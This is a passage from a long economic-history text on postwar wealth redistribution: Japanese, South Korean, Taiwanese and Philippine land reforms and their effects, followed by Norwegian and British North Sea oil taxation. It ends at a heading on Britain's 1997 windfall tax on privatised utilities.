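The price of a field thus fell from two and a half years' crop to a small fraction of one year's crop. Ouchi rounds the 1950 figure to 5 per cent of a year's crop and concludes that tenants got the land almost free. The many tenants who paid in 1947 or 1948 gave up a larger share of a harvest, though still far less than the officials of 1945 had intended. Inflation made the land reform more redistributive because it reduced the real value of what the state paid landlords, whereas in France it had reduced the value of what the state collected from the rich.

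About 38 per cent of Japan's farmland changed hands, mostly in 1948 and 1949. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 45.9 to 9.9 per cent. Some landlords fell into poverty, while others, who tended to be better educated than their neighbours, found work in village offices and farm cooperatives.

### The reverse course

By the time most of the land changed hands, the United States was losing interest in reforming Japanese business. For the first two years of the occupation, American policy had aimed to weaken Japan's power to wage war. As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, officials in Washington wanted Japan as an ally with a strong economy, and Congress disliked paying to feed a country whose factories stood idle. Conservative newspapers also attacked the reforms. In October 1947 the *Chicago Daily Tribune* called an order to list the families' belongings "the biggest burglary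 in history". Historians call the resulting change of policy the reverse course.

The American reversal of occupation policy mainly affected the break-up of large companies. In December 1947 the Japanese parliament passed a law against excessive concentrations of economic power, and within two months the liquidation commission had listed 325 companies for possible division. William Draper, the under secretary of the army and a former investment banker, opposed the programme. An American review board went through the list during 1948, and the commission finally split up only 11 companies. The large banks were exempt. In 1949 and 1953 parliament also relaxed the limits on companies owning one another's shares, and many of the former zaibatsu firms formed new groups around their banks.

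The measures against the families largely survived. Parliament passed the law removing their relatives from company posts in January 1948, as the reverse course was beginning, and MacArthur defended it to Draper as part of the same programme. In July 1951 the occupiers lifted the restrictions on the 56 designated people, and some of them returned to management. By then employees and other investors owned the shares, and none of the families regained control of a whole business group. The chance to break up big firms closed within about a year, but by then the transfer of their ownership had gone too far to reverse easily.

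Land reform was less vulnerable, partly because it was nearly complete and partly because it suited the new American policy. Wolf Ladejinsky, the occupiers' adviser on land, saw farmers who owned their fields as allies against communism, and the reform did not interfere with industrial recovery. In 1952, the last year of the occupation, parliament passed the Agricultural Land Act, which kept tight limits on the sale and leasing of farmland so that nobody could rebuild a large estate. Critics had predicted that the landlords would return as soon as the troops left.

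Landlords could then turn only to the courts. Many sued, arguing that the price violated the new constitution's guarantee of just compensation for property taken for public use. The Supreme Court of Japan rejected this argument on 23 December 1953, though Ouchi dates the ruling to 1956. The judges held that just compensation means a reasonable sum based on prices that the economic conditions of the time could support, and that it need not always equal such a price. They added that the law may limit the use and price of property for the public good, which can prevent a free-market price from forming. In 1965 parliament granted former landlords a payment in government bonds but returned no land.

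### How much the war had already done

The top 1 per cent of Japanese adults received 20 per cent of all personal income in 1938 and 6.4 per cent in 1945. Moriguchi and Saez, who estimated these shares from tax returns going back to 1886, found that the share of the top 0.1 per cent fell from 9.2 to 1.9 per cent over the same period. Nearly all of the fall came before the occupation began, and the occupation's reforms did not push top income shares any lower.

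Moriguchi and Saez attribute the fall mainly to the wartime government's economic controls. Before the war, large companies paid about 70 per cent of their profits as dividends. The government limited dividends from 1939, and by 1945 it had capped them at 5 per cent of a company's equity. It also froze farm rents, limited executives' bonuses and paid tenants more than it paid landlords for the same rice. Inflation reduced the value of bonds and savings. Allied bombing destroyed much property in Tokyo and Osaka, where most of the very rich lived, but it came too late to explain a fall that began in 1938.

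After adjusting for inflation, the estates of the richest 0.01 per cent of people who died each year were worth about 1/140 as much in 1949 as in 1936, and they kept shrinking during the first four years of the occupation. Before the war, these estates were about 100 times as large as those in the lower half of the top 1 per cent. By 1949 they were only 20 times as large, and the ratio barely changed for the next half century.

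The wartime controls had cut the income from property without changing who owned it. A Mitsui shareholder whose dividends were capped still had his shares and could expect higher dividends after the war. The levy and the liquidation commission took shares from their owners, and the land reform took land from landlords. Moriguchi and Saez give this loss of assets as one reason why the income share of the richest 1 per cent stayed low, at around 8 per cent, until the end of the century. They put more weight on lasting changes in Japan's laws and companies. These included a top income tax rate of 60 to 75 per cent between 1950 and 1988, inheritance tax rates above 70 per cent, and a 1947 law that ended the eldest son's right to inherit the whole estate. Companies also began to rely on banks rather than rich shareholders for money, and paid smaller dividends.

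All of these changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. In France, the share of the richest 0.1 per cent also fell steeply in the war and stayed low afterwards, although France never redistributed land or shares on the Japanese scale. High taxes on large incomes and estates may therefore have done more to keep the gap narrow than the transfer of assets did. The Japanese figures seem sound. Postwar tax returns omit most interest and many dividends, but even if the top 1 per cent had received all of this income in 1999, its share would have been 10.6 per cent, well below the prewar level.

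*The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002* (Moriguchi and Saez, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that drastic redistribution is difficult without a great shock. It also notes that Japan grew quickly both before the war, when income was highly concentrated, and after it, when it was not. This is evidence against the claim that the levy and the seizures ruined the country's prospects, but it does not prove that they helped, because a bombed economy that could borrow foreign technology could have grown fast for many other reasons.

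### How the new owners voted

Redistribution lasts longer when the people who gain from it will defend it. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) compares 6,408 villages, towns and cities in the 1955 general election to find out how Japan's new landowners voted. On average, 49 per cent of households in each place had received land, but the share varied widely. The paper estimates how the vote changed with that share, after controlling for population, prefecture and each place's vote in April 1947, before the land transfers began.

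Where the proportion of households receiving land was one standard deviation (24.5 percentage points) higher, the vote share of the two conservative parties was 1.47 points higher and that of the Socialists was 1.52 points lower. The effect on the Communists, who won 1 per cent of the vote, was close to zero. The conservative parties' combined share rose from 55.7 per cent in 1947 to 68.8 per cent in 1955. If the estimated effect was the same everywhere, the reform accounts for about 3 points of that 13-point rise.

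Places that received more land may have differed in ways that the data do not record. Chiang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only the variation in land received that is explained by how flat the local land is, since flat country had more large estates and more tenants. The estimated effect became at least four times as large. This method works only if flat land changed votes through land reform alone, which is doubtful because flat areas are also easier to reach by road and rail and attract more industry. Controls for rivers, coasts and rainfall do not fully resolve this problem, so the original, smaller estimate is safer.

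The results of a 1955 national survey are consistent with this. Men whose fathers had been tenant farmers were more likely than other men of their age to prefer the conservative parties and less likely to prefer the Socialists or Communists. The survey did not record whether each father had received land.

Gratitude is a poor explanation for the shift in votes, because all the main parties had supported the reform and a Socialist prime minister, Katayama Tetsu, led the government for part of it. Chiang and colleagues think that new property owners wanted political stability so they could keep what they had acquired, though their direct evidence comes from surveys in Taiwan. If they are right, the millions of small owners created by the reform helped protect it. The reform may also have made further redistribution less likely by moving votes away from the parties most likely to propose it.

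### Did the reform help farming?

Ramseyer (2015), in *The Fable of Land Reform*, rejects the common belief that the reform raised farm productivity. He treats a lease as a form of credit, since a farmer who rents a field gets the use of capital without having to buy it. The landlord, unlike a distant bank, knows which of his neighbours farm well. Ramseyer argues that by almost ending leases, the reform removed a source of capital for poor farmers and made it harder to direct land to those who would use it best. He reports that productivity grew more slowly where more land had changed hands. There was also little reason to expect a jump in output in the first years after the reform, since most former tenants went on farming the same small plots.

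Kitamura followed Japanese municipalities over a longer period and reached the opposite conclusion. Until the 1950s most farmers tilled their fields by hand or with animals. Japanese firms then adapted small American motor tillers to local soils, and cheap machines were available by the end of the decade. Kitamura compared places where owners farmed most of the land after the reform with places where more tenants remained, before and after the machines arrived. The proportion of owners after the reform was only weakly correlated with the proportion before it (0.25), partly because prefectures set different ceilings on what landlords could keep. He found similar results when he compared neighbouring municipalities across prefectural borders.

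Farmers who owned their land bought many more machines. Where the owners' share was one standard deviation higher, the number of tillers was about one standard deviation higher, an increase of nearly eight times the comparison group's very low average. Farm incomes also rose. With machines doing the heaviest work, families needed fewer workers, and younger sons and daughters left for jobs in the cities. The effects were stronger where more people belonged to farm cooperatives, farmers' main lenders. Kitamura suggests that owners could borrow against their land. If so, the cooperatives replaced at least some of the credit that Ramseyer says the reform destroyed.

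Estimates for the whole economy are less certain because they depend on a model of how workers and machines move between farms and factories. Kitamura (2018), in *Land Ownership and Development*, put the total gain between 1955 and 1974 at about 12 per cent of 1974 gross domestic product. The 2022 version uses a different model, in which national output per worker would have been about 1 per cent a year lower between 1947 and 1965 if the prewar obstacles to using farm machinery had remained. The loss in 1965 alone would have been 327 billion yen, nearly as much as the government had spent on the whole reform.

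Kitamura notes that Ramseyer and others who found no benefit or some harm looked mainly at the 1940s and 1950s, before the machines spread, and either used figures for whole prefectures or described the record without a statistical test. Both accounts can be right if the reform made it harder for farmers to borrow at first and helped them once there were machines worth buying. Neither account covers Ouchi's later complaint that the average farm remained tiny, and that the Act of 1952, which had kept the landlords from returning, also made it hard for a good farmer to rent or buy the land of a neighbour who had left for the city.

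## Land reform in South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines

American officers also governed the southern half of Korea after the war, and tenancy there was more widespread than in Japan. At the end of 1945 tenants worked 65 per cent of South Korea's farmland, and only 14 per cent of farm households owned all the land they farmed. Rents averaged 55 to 60 per cent of the harvest, according to Shin's *Land Reform in Korea, 1950*, and many landlords also made their tenants pay the land tax. But the Americans left the main decision to an elected Korean assembly in which landlords were strong, so landlords had four and a half years between the Japanese surrender and the start of the reform to decide what to do with their fields.

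### The Japanese land

American troops landed in southern Korea in September 1945, and within a month their military government had capped rents at a third of the harvest. In December it took over all Japanese property in the south, including 282,000 hectares of farmland, much of it good paddy. This was about 13 per cent of the south's farmland. A state body, the New Korea Company, collected the rents, which supplied about a third of the grain the military government procured.

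In 1947 a joint Korean and American committee drafted a law to buy out Korean landlords. The interim legislature revised it four times and shelved it in January 1948, arguing that an independent Korean government should decide the matter. The Americans then acted alone, but only on land that had belonged to Japanese owners. They began selling it to the tenants who farmed it on 22 March 1948, seven weeks before South Korea's first general election. About 554,000 households bought 246,000 hectares, with a limit of two hectares each. The price was three times a normal year's harvest, payable in grain over fifteen years. The Japanese owners had already been expelled, and no Korean landlord lost anything by the sale.

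### The law and its terms

South Korea's 1948 constitution promised farmland to the people who farmed it, so the new National Assembly argued mainly about the price. The agriculture ministry proposed paying landlords 150 per cent of a year's harvest and charging farmers 120 per cent. The assembly's industry committee, which the landlords' Korea Democratic Party dominated, wanted 300 per cent for both. In April 1949 the assembly settled on 150 per cent for landlords and 125 for farmers. The law came into force that June, although the government objected that it could not afford the difference. The committee then tried and failed to raise both prices to 240 per cent, and an amendment of 10 March 1950 raised the farmers' price to 150 per cent.

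The South Korean state bought all farmland whose owners did not farm it, and anything above three chungbo (about three hectares) that a farming household held. The tenant already working a field normally received it, so farms stayed about the same size. A tenant whose fields yielded 20 suk of rice a year (a suk is 144 kilograms) owed 30 suk for the land, or six a year for five years. Under the old rents he would have paid ten or more every year for as long as he farmed.

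The landlord received a bond for the same 30 suk. Each year the government was to pay him the cash value of six suk at the official grain price. Large owners lost part of their compensation to a sliding deduction, which began above 75 suk and reached 47 per cent on anything above 10,000 suk.

South Korean officials began distributing the land on 10 April 1950, and North Korea invaded on 25 June. The war interrupted the work, and they did not finish until February 1952.

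### What landlords sold first

Tenants worked about 1.45 million hectares in 1945. *Land Reform in Korea* (Park 2013) reproduces Cho Suk-gon's estimate of what happened to that land.

| What happened to the land | Thousand hectares | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Landlords sold it privately | 714 | 49 |
| The state sold it after taking it from Japanese owners | 273 | 19 |
| The state bought it from Korean landlords and distributed it | 302 | 21 |
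| Neither the state nor private buyers acquired it | 158 | 11 |

In South Korea, private sales moved more land than both official programmes together. About 184,000 hectares were sold by the middle of 1947, and another 459,000 over the next two years as a law became likely. The assembly passed a clause banning these sales from the date of the vote, but Korean laws took effect only on publication, so the government declared the clause unenforceable. The assembly corrected the wording in February 1950, too late to make a difference. Park leaves open whether the mistake was deliberate.

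Historians disagree about the terms of the private sales. Shin describes sales on the black market or on credit, above the legal price, and older critics wrote that landlords had forced tenants to buy. Park sides with research since the 1980s, which describes willing buyers and near-bargain prices. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the legal price was so low. The American price of three harvests in 1948 roughly matched land prices in the 1930s. A tenant who bought privately for two harvests would have paid a third less than the pre-war price and a third more than the law later required. For the farm yielding 20 suk, the extra cost would have been 10 suk, about one year's rent under the old system.

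That is a real loss to the tenant, but a small one compared with the gain from no longer paying rent. Landlords who sold early did better than those who waited for the bond, as became clear during the war. The sales therefore reduced the wealth that the reform took from landlords, but they transferred much of the land that the reform was meant to give to farmers. During the long debates over capital levies in the 1920s, owners who moved their money abroad put it beyond the state's reach. Korean landlords could only sell their fields to someone in Korea, and the obvious buyer was the tenant. They probably would not have sold so much land at such low prices if they had not expected the state to take it.

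### Why the programme fell short of its target

In 1949 the South Korean government aimed to distribute about 834,000 hectares, including formerly Japanese-owned land. Farmers received 577,000 hectares, or 69 per cent of the target. The Americans had already sold 246,000 of these, so the 1950 reform itself distributed only about 332,000. A later count that excludes land lost in the war gives lower figures. Nearly all of the formerly Japanese-owned land reached farmers, but only a little over half of the Korean landlords' land did.

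Some of the shortfall was land that landlords sold after the government had counted it. Much of the rest fell under exemptions. An owner could keep orchards, mulberry fields, school land, and a fifth of a hectare for the upkeep of each ancestral grave. He could also ask to postpone the purchase by saying he meant to take up farming again. Local land committees ruled on these requests. Shin describes their members as influential local men who helped landlords evade the law. Park notes that farmers held half of the civilian seats and thinks tenants took an active part, but he agrees that committees often spared landlords who lived in the village.

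Tenancy still nearly disappeared, because the target excluded all the land that landlords had sold before the count. Pure tenants made up 50 per cent of farm households in 1945, 21 per cent in 1949 and 4 per cent in 1951. Over the same period, the share of farmland under tenancy fell from 65 to about 8 per cent.

### Why an assembly with many landlords passed it

North Korea began redistributing landlords' fields without payment in March 1946. The Korea Democratic Party had opposed compulsory purchase, but by that September it accepted the policy, provided that landlords received compensation. In the same period the military government found in a survey that 77 per cent of people in the south favoured socialism or communism.

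The Americans wanted land reform for related reasons. In *Land reform in South Korea under the U.S. military occupation, 1945–1948*, Kim argues that they seriously intended to give land to tenants, to prepare the country for democracy as well as to stop communism. This contradicts the usual view that they offered a partial, short-term remedy against communism. *The greatest good for the greatest number*, a dissertation on American policy in Asia between 1945 and 1969, goes further than Kim and finds that American officials valued equal landownership for its own sake.

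North Korea's example and American pressure cannot fully explain the reform, because both were present in January 1948, when the interim legislature shelved the first bill. But by 1949 every adult could vote, about 70 per cent of the population lived on farms, and another election was due in May 1950. Landlords were also poorly placed to defend their property in public, since many had cooperated with the Japanese.

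The land reform law also cost South Korean landlords less than it would have in 1946. By June 1949 they had already sold half of their tenanted land, and the bonds they received as compensation gave them priority in buying former Japanese factories. Landlords who put their land into a school foundation could get twice the normal compensation and keep a position as the school's founder. The number of private universities and colleges rose from 10 in 1943 to 49 in 1953, although Park cannot say how much of the increase came from this rule.

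### Bonds, inflation and new fortunes

South Korea's land bonds were denominated in rice, which should have protected landlords from inflation, but they lost value because the government converted the rice into cash at an official price far below the market price and then paid late. Wholesale prices in Seoul rose about 26-fold between 1950 and 1953. The government paid most of what it owed for 1950 and 1951, very little for 1953 and nothing for 1954. By the legal deadline it had paid 28 per cent of the total. Ministers feared that releasing more cash would add to inflation, and farmers were also behind with their payments. Park cites an estimate that landlords' bonds for 11.8 million suk of rice were worth only 3 million suk at market prices, about a quarter of their face value.

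Few landlords could wait for payment on their bonds. More than four fifths held bonds for less than 50 suk. Many had fled to the southern port of Busan, where they sold their bonds at 30 to 60 per cent of face value to pay for food and rent.

The farmers received only part of what the landlords lost. They paid for the land in grain, which kept its value, while the state paid the landlords in cash that lost value. After compensating the landlords, the state kept 47 per cent of what it had collected on their former land and spent much of this on administration and farm improvement. A farmer with one hectare paid 30 per cent of his harvest for the land, 23 per cent in wartime tax and about 10 per cent in local charges. The total, about 63 per cent, was more than the old rent. Park estimates that about 450,000 of the roughly 1.5 million households that received land had parted with it by 1959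 without completing the legal transfer, although some of those farmers had died or disappeared in the war.

The people who made fortunes from the bonds were mostly not the landlords. Buyers of former Japanese companies could pay with bonds at face value, so anyone with cash could buy them from desperate landlords and exchange them for a factory. The founders of the Sunkyung and Hanwha groups, now among South Korea's largest conglomerates, both did this, and the head of the Doosan group bought his bonds at 30 per cent of face value. Bonds covered 43 per cent of the price of the companies sold. Hardly any landlords moved into business themselves. Of about 3,400 who qualified for help in doing so, 181 applied and 20 succeeded.

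The state gave up far more by selling former Japanese companies than it gained from land reform. The companies were worth about eleven times as much as the New Korea Company, and their factories employed roughly half of the country's industrial workers. The government sold them below market value to people with political connections, some of whom gave part of the profit to the ruling party. The sales took place in the same decade that land reform broke up one concentration of wealth, and the companies sold became the basis of another.

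### Rice yields and schooling

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, give the best estimate of the reform's economic effects. They start from the problem of sharecropping. A tenant who hands over half of his crop receives only half the reward for extra work, so he works less than an owner would. In their illustrative model, a farmer with skill z, land l and effort e grows a crop of

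y = z × l^0.2 × e^0.5

and effort costs him e². An owner chooses e to make y − e² as large as possible. A tenant who keeps half the crop does the same with 0.5y − e². With equal skill and equal land, the tenant puts in 63 per cent of the owner's effort and grows 79 per cent of the owner's crop. Giving him the field would raise output by about a quarter. The model also allows for a loss, because a ceiling on farm size stops the best farmers from expanding.

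To test this, Kim and Lee compared 125 counties. Tenants had worked 61 per cent of the land in the average county in the late 1930s, and counties with more tenancy had more to gain from the reform. Where the share of tenanted land had been 10 percentage points higher, rice yields per hectare grew about 5 percentage points more between 1933 and 1960. A world war, the partition of the country, the Korean War and the arrival of American aid all fell within that period, and any of them could have affected high-tenancy counties differently. *Tenancy, Land Redistribution, and Economic Growth*, a study of Korea between 1920 and 1960, also found that the reform raised productivity. Shin, using national figures, found no rise in farm productivity until 1958.

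The effect on schooling was smaller. Primary enrolment rose from 22 per cent in 1938 to 61 per cent in 1955. Counties where tenancy was 10 points higher gained an extra 0.3 to 1 point, but most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Even if the relationship held for all tenanted land, the reform would explain at most about 6 points of the 39-point rise. The evidence for secondary schools is firmer. Kim and Lee's coefficients imply a difference of about 1 point for each 10 points of tenancy, though their text gives 0.2 to 0.26. Former tenants could keep more of their harvest to pay school fees, but the government was also making primary school compulsory.

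### Taiwan

The government that reformed landholding in Taiwan had few ties to the people it dispossessed. The Kuomintang, the Chinese Nationalist party under Chiang Kai-shek, took over the island from Japan in 1945 and fled there in 1949 after losing the civil war to the Communists. Its leaders believed they had lost partly because peasants had supported the Communists. They owned little land on the island and, as Chiang and colleagues observe, met little resistance from landowners. Resistance was also dangerous, because the party had killed thousands of people while crushing an uprising in 1947 and governed under martial law.

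Taiwan's land reform had three stages, which the United States largely paid for. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the crop, when tenants had been paying an average of 57 per cent. From 1951 it sold public land, most of it taken from Japanese owners, especially sugar companies, for two and a half times the annual crop. In 1953 it passed a law to buy private holdings above about three hectares of average paddy, or six of dry land, and sell them to the tenants. Within the year it had transferred 139,000 hectares to about 195,000 households. Landlords received bonds payable in crops and shares in state companies, both worth less than the land.

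Many of these landlords were not rich. Much of the land the government took belonged to about 87,000 joint owners, who often shared a family plot. The speed of the reform made evasion difficult, but it also left little time to distinguish these owners from large proprietors.

*Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) compared about 250 townships and found that the reform contributed much less to Taiwan's later growth than economists had believed for decades. Rice yields rose by more than 40 per cent between 1950 and 1961, and the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of that. The sale probably helped by letting farmers on former sugar land plant a second crop of rice. The larger transfer of 1953 had no measurable effect on yields, but it pushed people, especially women, out of farming and into factories, probably because the new farms were too small to support a family.

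Different kinds of rent may explain why the Korean and Taiwanese results differ. Korean tenants mostly paid a share of the crop. Kim and Wang point out that Taiwanese tenants paid a fixed amount, so they already kept any extra rice they grew, and owning the field gave them less added reason to work harder.

The political effect in Taiwan resembled the one in Japan. Chiang and colleagues found that, in elections between 1972 and 1980, the Kuomintang did better where more tenant households had received land in 1953 and worse where more landlords had lost it.

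### The Philippines

Landowners in the Philippines helped to write the law. In 1952 Robert Hardie, an American adviser who had worked on the Japanese reform, recommended abolishing tenancy, and leading Filipino politicians denounced him. The 1955 land reform act let an individual keep 300 hectares of adjoining land, a hundred times the Korean limit. The 1963 code lowered this to 75 hectares, but Congress voted little money to carry it out. According to a University of South Africa account of a lecture on the three countries, the number of tenants rose in the Philippines between 1945 and 1965 while it fell in South Korea and Taiwan.

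The political scientist Jong-sung You argues in *Inequality and Corruption* that the three countries were in a similar position at independence, and that outside forces, chiefly the threat from communist states and American pressure, decided whether land reform succeeded. On this account, the countries later differed because of the reform. Philippine landowners kept enough wealth to buy votes, place relatives in government jobs and shape policy, while the landed class in South Korea and Taiwan lost that power. In an article summarised in Sino-NK's *Yongusil 92* (2017), You traces South Korea's industrial growth to land reform rather than to the military government that took power in 1961.

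The Philippines fits the first half of this argument imperfectly, because it had a communist threat of its own. The Hukbalahap, a guerrilla army with strong support among tenants, fought the government from 1946 until the mid-1950s. That threat receded once government forces defeated the guerrillas, whereas South Korea's government could not ignore North Korea, which had already given land away. The Philippines also lacked a large stock of land left by expelled colonists with which to begin. Three countries are too few to separate these causes. South Korea's sale of the Japanese factories shows that a country could remove its landlords and still have business owners close to those in power.

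The Philippines passed a stronger law in 1988, with a basic limit of five hectares per landowner, after a popular uprising had removed the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. The new president, Corazon Aquino, came from one of the country's largest landowning families. The law allowed companies to give farm workers shares instead of land, and her family's sugar estate, Hacienda Luisita, did so. The Supreme Court did not order the estate's land to be distributed until 2011.

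## Peacetime windfall taxes on oil and privatised utilities

Most of the large recoveries described so far followed a war or took place under an occupying army. But Norway and Britain took large sums from North Sea oil in peacetime, and in 1997 Britain taxed its privatised utilities up to thirteen years after selling them. Owners cannot move oilfields or water mains abroad, so governments had much longer to act than they did with bank deposits or bearer bonds.

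### Norway

In 1958 the Norwegian Geological Survey advised the foreign ministry to discount the chance of finding oil off the coast, according to Offshore Norge's *Norway's petroleum history*. Four years later the American company Phillips Petroleum asked for exclusive rights to the Norwegian part of the North Sea, and the government refused. In 1963 the government claimed the resources under the seabed for the state, and in 1965 it issued the first licences. Later governments therefore did not have to buy the resources back from private owners.

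Norway's early terms for oil companies were mild. Companies paid the ordinary company tax of 41.8 per cent and a 10 per cent royalty on the value of their output (Lund 2014, *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum*). Phillips found the large Ekofisk field in 1969. In 1972 parliament created a state oil company, Statoil, and the authorities gave it shares in new licences. The private companies in each licence paid Statoil's part of the exploration costs, so the state risked little if they found nothing.

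Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and in December 1974 the finance minister announced a new tax. Amoco, another American company, protested by cancelling South-East Tor, a small field due to start production in 1977. Valhall Industriminne's *Rows over royalties* reports that nobody has developed it since. Parliament passed the law anyway on 13 June 1975. It added a special petroleum tax of 25 per cent to the company tax, then 50.8 per cent, so the state took 75.8 per cent of each additional krone of profit. The combined rate rose to 85.8 per cent in 1980, after another jump in prices, and fell to 80.8 per cent when prices collapsed in 1986. Since 1992 it has been 78 per cent.

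Under the current rules, described in Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, a company with a profit of 100 kroner pays 22 in ordinary tax and 56 in special tax, which is 71.8 per cent of the remaining 78. For the special tax, it can deduct the full cost of an investment at once, and the state refunds the special tax value of any loss. The state therefore bears much of the cost of a dry well and takes most of the profit from a good one. If the whole 78 per cent worked this way, a company that built a platform for 100 and earned 130 from it would spend 22 and receive 28.6 after tax, a gain of 30 per cent, the same as without the tax. Lund calls this a neutral tax, since it should not put companies off any project that was worth doing before tax. He adds that the system suits a rich country, because the state has to pay out a great deal before it knows whether there will be any oil.

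The state also owns direct stakes in many fields, which raise its total share of the profit to as much as 91 per cent. Oil companies argued as late as 2003 that the tax made Norway unattractive. They wanted the combined rate cut from 78 to 53 per cent, according to World Oil's *International politics*. The government kept it at 78, and the number of companies on the Norwegian shelf rose from 30 to more than 50 over the decade. Soaring oil prices probably explain much of that increase, though Lund dates its start to 2003, when prices were still low.

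Since 1996 Norway has paid its oil revenue into a state fund that invests abroad. On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or about $2.3 trillion in Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). That is about $400,000 per resident. More than half of the fund's value comes from investment returns rather than oil money. World Finance's *Can Britain still create a Norway-style wealth fund?* puts annual spending from the fund at around 3 per cent of its value, the return the government expects in the long run. Parliament could vote to spend more, since the limit is only a guideline. Some advocates of public funds that would hold shares in AI companies treat Norway's fund as a model.

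### Why the state's position improved with time

The American economist Raymond Vernon gave the best-known explanation for tax rises like Norway's in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He called it the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, and the government knows little about the business and may doubt that there is anything to find. Once the company has invested, it cannot take the mine or platform away, officials have learned how the industry works, and other companies would gladly take over the proven site. The original terms then look too generous, and the government can demand better ones.

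Suppose an oil platform costs £100 million to build and then earns £20 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Ignoring interest, the state can ask for at most half of the £200 million before construction, because the company will not build at a loss. Once the platform is built, the company is better off pumping than leaving as long as it keeps some of the earnings, so the state could take nearly all of the £200 million.

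In Vernon's account the redistributive option grows with time instead of closing, so the time-consistency problem that worries savers works in the state's favour.

The state can raise taxes on investments a company has already made, but it loses this advantage whenever it wants the company to invest again. In 1975 Norway could raise taxes on existing platforms, but it could not make Amoco build at South-East Tor. Lund warns that companies that have seen taxes rise on existing fields will worry about further increases before they start new ones. He suggests keeping the tax stable and increasing the state's ownership share only in new licences.

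Vernon's argument also works badly where the company's value lies in something it can move or withhold, such as patents, skilled engineers or a worldwide sales network. A government that takes over such a company's factory may be unable to run it or sell its products.

Contracts and treaties can also protect the original terms. Some governments sign clauses promising not to change them, and many investment treaties let foreign companies sue governments before international tribunals. Venezuela took over ConocoPhillips's oil projects in 2007, and in 2019 a tribunal ordered it to pay the company more than $8 billion.

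### Britain

Britain had few such obstacles. Abdo explains in *The Story of the UK Oil and Gas Taxation Policy* that British licences gave companies a right to the oil they produced, but not to the oil in the ground, and left the government free to change the terms. In 1975 parliament introduced Petroleum Revenue Tax, which applied to each field separately once it had recovered its costs. Together with a royalty of 12.5 per cent and ordinary company tax, it was supposed to secure 70 per cent of net oil revenue for the state. A minister told parliament that March that the figure for an illustrative large field was 71 per cent (Hansard, 1975).

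Parliament raised the petroleum tax in stages from 45 to 75 per cent as oil prices climbed, and in 1981 Margaret Thatcher's government briefly added another duty. Conservative governments began lowering oil taxes in 1983. They abolished the royalty on new fields in the northern North Sea and increased tax allowances, because they expected future fields to be smaller and more expensive. In 1993 they cut the petroleum tax from 75 to 50 per cent and abolished it for new fields to encourage investment, according to HMRC's manual *The taxation of the UK oil industry*.

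Abdo argues in *The Taxation of UK Oil and Gas Production* that the reliefs mostly gave money away. He examined the 14 fields that qualified for the 1983 concessions and asked whether each would have earned 15 per cent a year, the industry's usual target. Eight would have earned well over that without any relief. Four fell short even with it, but companies developed them anyway. Only two small fields might have depended on the concession, and both closed in 1992. These returns are based on the oil prices that followed, which nobody knew in 1983, but the reliefs look even less necessary under a price forecast from that year.

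His case against the 1993 cut is weaker. By 1999 output had risen by 42 per cent, with oil at $18 a barrel against $17 in 1993, so higher prices cannot explain the growth. Cheaper drilling technology might explain it, and companies had planned some of the new fields before the cut. The cost to the treasury is clearer. The state collected £4.8 billion in 1986 and £2.6 billion in 1999, although output was 38 per cent higher and oil cost more. Abdo calculates that the 1986 take per barrel would have raised £6.6 billion in 1999. That probably overstates the loss, because some of the 1986 revenue was tax on the previous year's profits, when oil was far more expensive.

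British governments later raised taxes again, more than once. The table gives the combined rate on profits from fields approved after the 1993 change. The figures for the supplementary charges come from HMRC's *Background quality report and guidance to oil and gas statistics September 2025* (2025).

| From | Britain (per cent) | Norway (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 33 | 78 |
| 2002 | 40 | 78 |
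| 2006 | 50 | 78 |
| 2011 | 62 | 78 |
| 2015 | 50 | 78 |
| 2016 | 40 | 78 |
| May 2022 | 65 | 78 |
| January 2023 | 75 | 78 |
| November 2024 | 78 | 78 |

Norway's tax rate was already high when prices rose, so the state took most of the profit from each boom without passing a new law. Britain had to legislate each time. The economist Kemp observes that Petroleum Revenue Tax usually went up with the oil price and often came down more slowly, and that producers could never count on stable taxes. In 2016 the government cut that tax to zero for the older fields too.

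After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain introduced the Energy Profits Levy, which by 2024 had raised its tax rate on oil and gas profits to match Norway's. Britain could still introduce such a tax 58 years after issuing its first licences, but by then its output was about a quarter of its 1999 peak. Petroleum Revenue Tax now costs the state money, because owners of old fields can set the cost of dismantling them against profits taxed long ago. HMRC's *Government revenues from oil and gas production September 2025* (2025) records repayments of £0.4 billion in 2024–25. In July 2026 the government published a draft law to replace the Energy Profits Levy, when it ends, with a 35 per cent levy on exceptional oil and gas revenues (HMRC, 2026).

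### What the two countries kept

By 2014, Britain and Norway had produced similar amounts of oil and gas, equivalent to 42.8 billion and 40 billion barrels respectively, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Did the U.K. Miss Out on £400 Billion Worth of Oil Revenue?* In 2014 prices, the British state had received $470 billion, or $11.0 a barrel, and the Norwegian state $1,197 billion, or $29.8 a barrel.

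Luck explains some of the gap. Britain pumped more of its oil in the low-price years of the 1980s and 1990s, and sold it for an average of $47 a barrel against Norway's $57. But the Norwegian state kept about 52 cents of each dollar of sales and the British state about 23, so the price difference explains only a small part of the gap. Norway also had more very large fields, which cost less per barrel to run and so left more profit to tax.

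About half of the gap came from ownership. Norway's direct stakes and Statoil's dividends brought in $9.8 a barrel. Britain had owned stakes too, through the British National Oil Corporation and British Gas, but sold them in the 1980s for roughly £1.2 billion. Cabinet Office advisers had warned in 1980 that the sale would bring in cash at the expense of much larger income later. However, Norway's direct stakes cost the state $21.4 billion, in 2014 prices, between 1985 and 1988 before they began to pay.

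The institute estimates that Britain would have raised $727 billion more at Norway's revenue per barrel, or about $11,000 for each British resident. That would not have made Britain rich in the way Norway is, because Norway has less than a tenth as many people. Britain also spent its oil revenue as it arrived, so it has no fund comparable to Norway's.

### The 1997 tax on privatised utilities

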